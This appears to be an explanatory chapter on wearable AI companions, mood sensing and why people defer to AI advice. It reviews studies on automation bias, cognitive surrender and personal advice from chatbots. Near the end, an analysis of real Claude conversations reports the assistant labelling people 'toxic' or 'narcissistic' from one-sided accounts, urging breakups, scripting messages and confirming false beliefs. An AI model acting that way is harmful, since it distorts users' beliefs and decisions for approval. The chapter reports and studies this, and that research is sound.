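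Stress is even harder to detect in daily life. In a laboratory, researchers know when the stressful task began. Outside it they have to ask the wearer, who may be running for a bus at the time. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) looked for patterns that hold across people and tested its method on four laboratory datasets, one from driving and two from unrestricted daily life. The paper describes this as the first study of a stress detector across such a wide range of data, so a device's laboratory score should not be taken as a guide to how well it works in daily life. The study focused on people with opioid use disorder, whose responses to stress can change dramatically depending on when they take their daily medication, so the same person's stress can be easier to detect at some hours than at others.

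A device could improve by spending a few weeks asking its wearer how they feel and learning from the answers. That would help it account for differences between bodies, but it wouldn't help it infer the manager's mood, because the manager wears no sensor and won't be answering its questions.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector can give mostly false alerts if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a wearable checks every five minutes whether its wearer is distressed, which comes to 1,000 checks in about five waking days. If the wearer is distressed during 50 of those checks, a detector that catches 80% of the distress will give 40 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 checks, it will give 95 false alerts. Only 40 of the 135 alerts, or about 30%, are right, and the wearer gets roughly 18 false alerts a day.

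The result depends on how common distress is as well as on the detector:

| Situation | Distressed windows per 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Ordinary days, with a detector that catches 70% and wrongly flags 30% | 50 | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| Tense meetings, with the original detector | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

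The detector in the second row has a balanced accuracy of 70%, the average in *Synheart Capacity*. The third row is more favorable for the salary meeting, because an employee asking for more money is probably stressed, so an alert is probably right. But the employee learns very little from the alert, since anybody could have guessed the stress without a sensor.

Designers can make a detector stricter. If it caught only half of the distress but wrongly flagged just 1% of the other windows, it would give 25 true alerts and about 10 false ones. They can also make it wait for several flagged windows in a row, which would prevent false alerts from climbing a flight of stairs. Neither change helps much if the wearer has a fever or the model consistently misclassifies that person's body signals.

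### Meta's mood log

Meta filed a patent application on inferring mood, US 2026/0182881, in December 2025, and it became public on July 2, 2026. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) describes it as a granted patent, but publication does not mean a patent office has approved it. Meta has not announced such a product, and told reporters that its patents often cover concepts it may never build.

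In the design that The Hacker News (2026) describes, a phone, watch, smart speaker or pair of glasses records and transcribes the user's speech. A model then estimates emotion from the words and from how the user says them, including tone, pace, sighs and laughter. The system stores each estimate with the time, place and activity, and summarises patterns over a day or a month. In one example, the system tells the user that they sigh most before bed and are happiest with friends. The filing also covers pupil size, blinking, eye moisture and phone habits, such as which posts the user likes.

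The patent application's stated use is a fitness coach that eases off when the wearer seems tired or discouraged and may "admonish" them if it infers that they are slacking. But the three independent claims, which define the invention most broadly, cover emotional analysis by itself, and workouts appear only in narrower dependent claims. The application therefore extends well beyond fitness coaching. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* suggests that a log of moods would be valuable to a company that sells targeted advertising.

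In this design, each mood estimate comes with a citation, which would help wearers check it. For example, a reading of anger might appear beside the harsh words that prompted it, and the wearer could recall that they were quoting a film. Citations help less when the estimate is based on tone, because a transcript of "fine, thanks" doesn't show why the software inferred sadness. The summaries are even harder to check. "Happiest with friends" might mean only that the wearer laughs more in company, which most people do whether or not they are happier.

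Amazon tried a simpler version in 2020 with its Halo wristband. Its Tone feature analysed the pitch and pace of the wearer's voice and showed them how they came across. It processed the recordings on the wearer's phone and then deleted them. Amazon discontinued the Halo line in 2023.

### UbiMyTherapist

Researchers at the University of Ottawa have built a prototype called UbiMyTherapist, meant to bring mood readings from a smartwatch into conversations with a language model. In Al Ghoul's design, one program estimates emotion from the user's pulse and stores each estimate with the time. When the user writes "I lost my friend and I am not feeling good", the system retrieves their medical history, relevant passages from a textbook on cognitive behavioural therapy and a summary of their recent emotional state, such as a week of raised stress. It sends these with the message to GPT-4o, which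 writes the reply.

Al Ghoul tested the prototype with 24 people, who each played the part of a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend, or a person with borderline personality disorder. Each participant talked by text to four versions of the system and rated each version from 1 to 5. Five mental health professionals then rated transcripts from three of the participants.

| Version | Users: feels like therapy | Users: empathy | Professionals: overall |
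|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.25 | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| With instructions to act as a therapist | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.82 |
| With instructions and the textbook | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.66 |
| Full prototype, adding personal history and mood record | 4.50 | 4.58 | 4.02 |

Users preferred the full prototype, and its lead over the textbook-only version was statistically significant on all five questions. In the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, Al Ghoul says the results confirmed that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference".

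The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it used no real-time emotional data. The participants were playing characters, so Al Ghoul wrote a plausible 30-day mood record for the system to match each character's story. The test therefore shows how the system performs when its readings are correct. The full prototype also added the character's personal history along with the mood record, so either could explain the improvement. Most of the improvement over plain GPT-4o came from the written instructions, which need no sensor. The order of testing may have contributed too, since two thirds of the participants saw the full prototype last.

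A fairer test would give some participants a deliberately wrong mood record and see how this affected the advice. The watch does not yet trigger support by itself, but this is planned. Another project, *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), has built EmBot, a working chatbot that offers this kind of support, and interviewed mental health experts about it. Longer trials are to follow.

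### When the reading is wrong

Some advice does little harm if the mood reading behind it is wrong. A suggestion to breathe slowly takes a calm person only a few seconds. In the salary meeting, a wrong reading could do more harm. Suppose the employee is talking fast because $87,000 suddenly seems within reach, and the earpiece classifies this as stress. It might whisper "ask for time", which would help someone who was panicking but would make this employee lose momentum. The employee can't tell from the whisper that the advice rests on a guess about their pulse.

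A language model can make a mood detector's errors worse if it receives only the detector's label. A detector might be 55% confident that its wearer is stressed, but the word "stressed" in a prompt doesn't convey that uncertainty. The model may then respond sympathetically to a feeling the wearer doesn't have. Including the confidence score in the prompt would help, as would asking the wearer how they feel before responding.

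Random errors tend to cancel out over a month, so a monthly summary can be more accurate than any single reading, but consistent errors remain. If a wearer's heart races on weekday mornings because they cycle to work, a system that ignores the cycling could report, based on 20 mornings of data, that their job makes them anxious. It could then advise them to look for another job.

Wearers can disagree with the device's reading of their mood, and often will. Someone who is enjoying a party is unlikely to accept that they are miserable. But feelings are often vague, and there is no outside fact to check them against, as there would be for a date or a price. When people are unsure how they feel, they might trust the device's reading over their own.

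There is some evidence that people would trust a machine's reading of their feelings. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed men photographs of women while playing sounds that the men believed were their own heartbeats. The men rated a photograph as more attractive if the false heartbeat had changed while they looked at it. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Springer, Hollis and Whittaker had people write about their feelings while software supposedly rated the mood of the text. The ratings were random, but some users still found reasons to trust them. Both experiments were brief, and neither shows that people who wear a mood tracker for months stop consulting their own feelings.

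Some professionals in Al Ghoul's study thought that such data could help clients identify what triggers their stress and become more aware of themselves, which would increase their agency. Others worried that relying too much on the signals would draw attention away from the client's own account, or that some clients would find constant measurement dehumanising. The effect on agency may depend on how the device presents its reading. For example, the message "Your heart rate was up at three o'clock; what was happening?" lets the wearer interpret the signal instead of telling them that they were anxious.

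If wearers defer to the device about their feelings, its mistakes also become harder to detect. Developers judge a mood detector partly by comparing its readings with what wearers report. If a wearer sees "stressed" on the screen and then reports feeling stressed, developers will count the reading as correct and may add the answer to the detector's training data. The detector's measured accuracy would rise even if it had become no better at detecting mood. To avoid this, developers would have to ask wearers how they feel before showing them the reading.

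## Why people defer to machine advice

A wearer who feels fine but accepts a screen's reading of "stressed" is showing automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's errors or to miss what it fails to flag. Psychologists first studied this bias in aircraft cockpits. By the 1990s, computers in many airliners monitored the instruments and prompted the crew to act. Researchers using simulators found that people sometimes followed the computer's prompts even when the instruments contradicted them.

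### Following and missing

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick and pressing buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a point on the map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, stayed silent for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers had told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not.

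On average, students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. When the aid gave no alert, the students who had it missed 41% of the events, compared with 3% for students without an aid.

A wearer can go wrong by treating an AI companion's silence as an all-clear, even though most worries about these companions are about people following bad advice. In the salary meeting, the manager might mention in passing that the $83,000 replaces the annual bonus. An employee without an earpiece would have to listen for such things, but one who expects a whisper whenever something important comes up may let it pass. LlamaPIE, the whispering prototype, missed about a quarter of the moments that called for help.

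The students underestimated the aid. It was 94% reliable, and their average guess was about 82%. In Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka offers other explanations. People take mental shortcuts, they make less effort when they share a job, even with a computer, and they tend to treat computers as authorities. The article adds that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt themselves before they doubt the machine. The same could easily happen to a wearer who has lost track of a conversation.

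Trained pilots also made these mistakes. In a more realistic simulation, the researchers reminded pilots that there were five other signs of an engine fire besides the computer's warning. Virtually all of them still shut down an engine in response to a false warning. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People can sincerely say they treat machine advice carefully and still not do so, which makes a wearer's assurance that they always think before repeating what the companion whispers weak evidence that they do.

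Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, attributes much of this to attention. People become complacent about an automated task when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. The students had a joystick to control. An employee asking for a raise has to follow what the manager says, plan a reply and keep a pleasant face, all while checking the whispered advice.

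### How far advice moves people

Advice about a quantity, such as a price or a salary, can move people part of the way. Psychologists measure this by asking for an estimate, giving advice and then asking again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

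If someone first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, the weight they gave the advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. An employee who plans to ask for $90,000, is advised to ask for $87,000 and settles on $88,000 gives the advice a weight of two thirds.

People usually give advice too little weight. They typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when averaging the two opinions would be more accurate (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

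The best weight to give advice depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose a person's estimates are typically off by 10 and the adviser's by 5, their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The best weight is then 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 0.8, which reduces the typical error to about 4.5. Someone who moved only a third of the way toward the advice would typically be off by 6.9. So a weight of 0.75 might be far too high for a poor adviser and slightly too low for a good one.

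The measure also needs a first estimate, a limitation that matters a lot for wearables. If the earpiece suggests "eighty-seven" before the employee has thought of a figure, there is nothing to compare the final answer with. The employee may not be able to tell how much the advice influenced them either.

### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm Aversion* that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people used admissions data to predict how well real business students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model make 15 such forecasts, along with the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat their own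 forecasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to driving. A driver who picks a slow route will usually dismiss the mistake, but may lose confidence in a GPS that makes the same one.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included forecasting the popularity of songs and whether people would be attracted to each other, which most people would probably consider matters for human judgment.

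The weight of advice helps to explain how people can show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and a person's advice a weight of 0.3 shows appreciation. But if they have to choose between their own estimate and the algorithm's, they will probably keep their own, because 0.4 is closer to ignoring the algorithm (0) than to adopting its answer (1). The result will look like aversion. Consistent with this, Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people had to make this choice.

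This can't be the whole explanation, because in one of Dietvorst's studies the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts, and seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. People may also trust an algorithm they know little about but quickly lose confidence when they see it err.

A wearer whose AI companion gives them the wrong name for a neighbour finds out as soon as they use it, but may never learn that its salary advice was bad. Wearers could therefore abandon a device over small, embarrassing mistakes, but keep trusting one whose errors on larger questions they never see.

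A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People who wear an AI companion can always reword the lines it suggests. An employee who changes "what would get us to eighty-seven?" to "could we do eighty-seven?" may feel that the line is now their own, although the device supplied the figure.

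### Cognitive surrender

In those experiments the advice was typically a number or a prompt. A chatbot can also give reasons, and it will answer almost any question. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use a chatbot to solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

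Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, and registered their predictions in advance. Each participant faced seven puzzles. Most participants could consult an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same page, and were free to ignore it. The researchers controlled its accuracy through hidden instructions, chosen at random, to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

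In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates the harm the AI did, because people without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer that the faulty assistant supplied. The drop in accuracy, 14.3 points across all the puzzles, is a better guide. People consulted the assistant on 52.8% of the puzzles. If having it on the page made no difference to anyone who didn't open it, a wrong answer from the AI led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right in about 27 of every 100 consultations. By the same reasoning,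 correct advice prevented a mistake in about 46 of every 100.

Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave observed what they call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a defined task but stays in charge of the reasoning. An employee offered a salary of $87,000 is offloading if she asks a device what that comes to per month after tax and then decides for herself whether it is enough. If she instead asks the device whether to take the offer and repeats its answer, she has surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense.

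The paper estimated how common surrender and offloading were from the puzzles on which participants consulted the AI and it was wrong. In 73% of these cases, participants followed the wrong answer, which the paper counted as surrender. In 20%, they rejected it and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. In the other 7%, they rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

These categories are rough. Someone who read the assistant's explanation carefully and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered. On the puzzles where the AI was right, a person who checked its answer would look the same as one who copied it. So the 73% measures how often people accepted wrong answers, and only indirectly how much they thought about them.

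### "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right, while Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether people answer at all. Admitting ignorance protects people from acting on a bad guess. In the salary meeting, that might mean saying "let me think about it until Monday".

Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. The questions were hard for people, and the researchers also chose them so that the AI would fail. Online text seldom mentions such details, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered five of the six correctly, though all three failed to identify the car that a character drives in an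 Italian comedy. The experiments therefore test how people respond to wrong answers from AI and can't be used to estimate how often AI is wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with answers saved in advance. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

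The second experiment added payment and a question about confidence. Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Without payment, average confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, but the share of correct answers was 28% without AI and 10% with it. Payment barely changed how often people declined, but it led people who could consult the AI to consult it less often and get more answers right.

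Payment may have had a weak effect because participants forgot about it, so in the third study the researchers reminded them before every question. They also dropped the confidence ratings, in case those had encouraged guessing. The fourth and last study (the fifth experiment, since the first study had two versions) is the closest match to an AI companion. It was the same as the third except that the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, whether or not the participant wanted it.

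| Condition | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Unrequested advice, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Unrequested advice, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, unrequested advice raised the share of wrong answers from 38% to 92%. The share of right answers fell by 20 points, so the advice did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Some people must have dropped a right answer that they knew or could have worked out.

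Playing for money helped less than one might hope. Participants who played for money and received unrequested advice answered 14% of questions correctly and 79% incorrectly, which works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions. Those without AI lost about four cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

These results give no sign that people resist unrequested advice more easily, even though they have not chosen to rely on it. Accuracy was slightly lower with unrequested advice than with advice on request, but the two conditions come from separate experiments, so the gap could be due to chance. There was also little room for a difference, because unpaid participants in the third experiment requested advice for an average of 5.3 of the six questions anyway.

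Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result because the advice was wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. If the AI tools they had used before were usually right, they could reasonably expect this one to be right too, and the experiment was an unusual case where it wasn't. Low effort may also help explain the result. The base payment was 30 pence, and the researchers counted blank responses and random typing as declining. A bored participant who might have left the box empty without AI could instead copy what was on the screen.

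Neither point fully explains the results. People who were copying just to get through the survey had no reason to report confidence of 76, and money should have made bored people more careful than it did. Still, the experiment shows that people accept confident answers to trivia they know little about. It doesn't show whether they would accept a stranger's figure for their own salary as readily, since they usually have an opinion about that. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" just as rarely when the AI is usually right.

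A companion can offer an answer before its wearer notices they don't have one. Without the companion, the employee in the salary meeting might have paused, realised they didn't know whether $87,000 was fair and asked for a few days to find out. If the companion whispers a figure first, the employee may leave without learning that they needed more information, even if the figure is reasonable.

### When deference is sensible

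An aid can cause new errors and still be worth having. In Skitka's flight experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Correct prompts added about 11 correct responses, while wrong and missing prompts took away about six. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. But that calculation treats all events as equally important, and in a real cockpit missing one engine fire matters more than missing many radio calls.

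Shaw and Nave's participants also did slightly better with the assistant, even though it was wrong about half the time. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, and people without it solved 46%. If their behaviour had stayed the same, access would have helped as long as the AI was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. This threshold is low because the puzzles were hard and many people would have given the AI's wrong answers anyway. A bad adviser would do much more damage on questions that people usually get right by themselves.

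Second-guessing a good adviser can also make decisions worse. Suppose an AI is right 85 times in 100. Someone who always follows it will score 85. Someone who corrects five of its errors but overturns ten of its right answers will appear more independent but score only 80. Overruling the AI improves the score only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Someone who corrected eight errors and overturned three right answers would score 90.

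Overreliance means following wrong advice when the person could have done better without it. By that standard, the blind follower may overrely in up to 15 cases and the second-guesser in up to ten, even though the blind follower gets the better score. In an experiment where the advice is always wrong, like Marcoccia and colleagues', the second-guesser would look like the better user. Such an experiment can detect too much trust but not too little. Shaw and Nave's design is fairer in this respect because the AI was sometimes right.

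*Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, defines overreliance more broadly, to include handing an AI a decision it should not be making. It also distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a willingness to rely on something. Overreliance can have causes other than trust, such as a wish to avoid responsibility. An employee might doubt the earpiece's advice but repeat it anyway, so they can blame the device if the negotiation goes badly.

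Deference makes sense when the adviser is more reliable than the person on that kind of question and checking each answer would take more effort than it is worth. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best available choice. A person who looks into an adviser's record and then follows it without examining each answer has still exercised judgement in deciding to trust that adviser.

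A wearer can learn from experience how reliable some of a companion's advice is. After a month of hearing it whisper people's names, they will know roughly how often the names are right. They can't build a similar record for salary advice, because they negotiate rarely and never see what a different reply would have achieved. No one can score advice about whether to prefer money to free Fridays. The wearer also has information that the device may lack, such as how tired they are of the job. The case for deferring is therefore much weaker for advice about what to want than for a name or a date, even if both come in the same voice.

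### What raises and lowers deference

It is unclear whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong machine advice. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the AI, these people solved 33% of the puzzles, compared with 47% for people who had no limit. But once they had asked for advice, they were no more likely to follow it when it was wrong (72% with the time limit and 75% without it). A later analysis that pooled all three experiments did find that time pressure raised the odds of surrendering to wrong advice rather than successfully correcting it, but the estimate was very imprecise, compatible with anything from almost no effect to a nearly tenfold increase.

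Conversation allows much less than 30 seconds. With LlamaPIE's estimated delay, a whisper ends one to two seconds after the other person stops talking, and the wearer then has perhaps another second before the silence becomes awkward, which is too little time to look up a market salary. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments also had to open a chat and type a question, which gave them a moment to think for themselves. Wearers get advice without doing anything, so it would be surprising if they deferred less.

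People judge machine advice more carefully when they have more at stake, at least if they also get feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become more discerning rather than more suspicious. But they still solved only 46% of the puzzles when the AI was set to be wrong, compared with 64% without the AI.

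The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of the two helped. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people without telling them whether they were right, and found only modest improvements. The tasks were too different for a clean comparison, but the results suggest that feedback may matter more than money. If so, the employee in the salary meeting lacks the more useful of the two. They have thousands of dollars a year as a reason to think hard, but they won't find out whether the advice was good.

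Having to answer for a decision can also make people less deferential. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people relied less blindly on an automated aid when they were accountable for accuracy. An employee who has to explain the new salary to a spouse that evening may therefore listen to the earpiece more critically. The effect could weaken if "the AI suggested it" became an acceptable explanation.

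Expertise can lead people to defer too little. Logg and colleagues found that experienced professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Yet the pilots in the simulator obeyed a false fire warning, perhaps because the alarm seemed to demand action, whereas the forecasters had time to compare the advice with their own opinion. Advice whispered during a negotiation is probably more like the alarm, so a wearer's experience may protect them less than they expect.

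People also differ in how readily they defer. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were better at resisting them. These correlations don't show that teaching people to distrust AI would improve their decisions, since it could just as well make them second-guess good advice.

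How advice sounds may also affect whether people defer to it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when an answer reads smoothly, people need less knowledge before they feel ready to reply. Their experiments can't separate this from two other explanations, that people trusted the AI or that having an answer in front of them made committing feel easier. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people attribute human qualities to AI, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that fluent language is a strong cue for people to perceive a mind behind it, because until recently only people could produce it. They list voices among the features designers use to make a system seem human.

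People may therefore defer more to a voice than to text, but the evidence from Shaw and Nave and from Marcoccia and colleagues comes from written answers. A whisper could also reduce deference because it is so short. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that showing an AI's reasoning can make people more willing to defer to it, and a device limited to three words has no room to give its reasoning or express doubt.

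The same paper describes a mistake called the fallacy of composition, in which people see an AI do well on a narrow task and conclude that it is competent at others. This inference is often fair for people, because someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at related ones, but it is less reliable for AI. The wearer of a companion would have many chances to make this mistake, because the device answers easy and hard questions in the same conversation. It might correctly supply a name at a party, the date of a dentist appointment and the platform for a train, all of which the wearer can confirm within minutes. After a few hundred such successes, the wearer may trust the device when it suggests a salary, although they have seen no evidence that its advice on salaries is reliable.

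## What happens to people who take personal advice from AI

The puzzles and film questions in those experiments had right answers, so the researchers could count mistakes. Researchers who study personal advice can't check a decision to apologise to a sister or leave a job in the same way, so they usually measure other things, such as whether people act on the advice and how they feel some weeks later.

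### A trial with 2,302 people

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 participants, a representative UK sample, each chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. Most of them then discussed a problem in that area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% came back to report what they had done and how they were.

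Of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, because the chatbot gave tips even in conversations about hobbies. Discussing a problem therefore raised the figure by only 16 percentage points. These figures are also self-reported, and following the advice could mean anything from taking an evening walk to quitting a job.

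Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the AI's advice. The figure was also above 60% for the highest-stakes advice, which was identified using software that rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggestions were. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to what is at risk.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. Someone with a worrying symptom who follows advice to see a doctor has not trusted a machine too much. The trial shows that many people act on reasonable advice about serious problems, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice.

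In the same study, telling the chatbot to be especially careful, or to suggest concrete steps, had no reliable effect on how many people followed its advice. Giving the chatbot the participant's background and questionnaire answers raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect could be larger for an AI companion that had listened to its wearer for months, because it would know far more about them.

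The advice did little for people's well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed tips about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

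The study compared two kinds of conversation with a chatbot. It had no group that talked to a friend or to no one, so AI advice might still be better or worse than a friend's advice or none. A conversation about a career might also be useful without changing someone's answers to a mood questionnaire three weeks later.

Daily advice could have effects that a single conversation doesn't. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations for some people, had a profile drawn from a survey for others, and started afresh each day for the rest. Over the week, people changed their views of how competent and useful the chatbot was and how close they felt to it. These changes had more to do with repeated use than with personalisation. Seeking the chatbot's advice could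 also affect how willing people said they were to ask other humans for advice.

But everyone in the study used a chatbot, and the researchers randomised only the personalisation. Their evidence about repeated use therefore comes from comparing the same people early and late in the week. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since people's answers may drift when they fill in the same survey every day.

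### Scripts and verdicts

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use AI advice outside experiments by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The paper calls a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Deferring to AI or losing a skill counts only if it leads to one of those three results.

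A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, on a four-step scale from none to severe.

| Potential for | A mild case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI lets a small factual mistake stand | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user routinely leaves moral judgement to the AI |
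| Distorted actions | The user asks for direction on a minor decision | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. Software then grouped similar cases and summarised each group, so nobody had to read private chats.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total. A wearable AI companion that is present during its wearer's dinners and arguments would mostly deal with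 relationships and lifestyle.

Some users asked for scripts. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and gave timing instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges.

Other users asked Claude to judge whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Based only on the user's account, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users rarely objected.

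A few conversations contained signs that harm had followed. In roughly 270 conversations, or 0.018% of the total, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, users had taken on false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still held these beliefs. The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgement, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a person who has adopted someone else's judgement has no reason to complain about it.

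In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they had come to believe something false. A thumbs-up therefore seems to record whether someone was pleased at the time. The share of problem conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who was giving ratings.

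Sharma and colleagues reasonably regard their counts of actual harm as a minimum, since few people return to a chatbot to say that they regret taking its advice. Their counts of potential harm, however, could be too high. A partner whom Claude called abusive may have been abusive, and someone who copied out a breakup message may have been glad of it, or might have written a crueller one alone. The transcripts can't establish how much harm the advice caused, because there is no record of what similar people did without AI.

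The rating method also adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four steps. Severe cases of distorted belief are so rare that if the model had wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of them would be mistakes.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate for people who depend heavily on AI. One group of users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, the user had no working support from friends, family or professionals. The chatbot may have replaced that support, or the users may have turned to it because they had nobody else.

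### Advice that flatters

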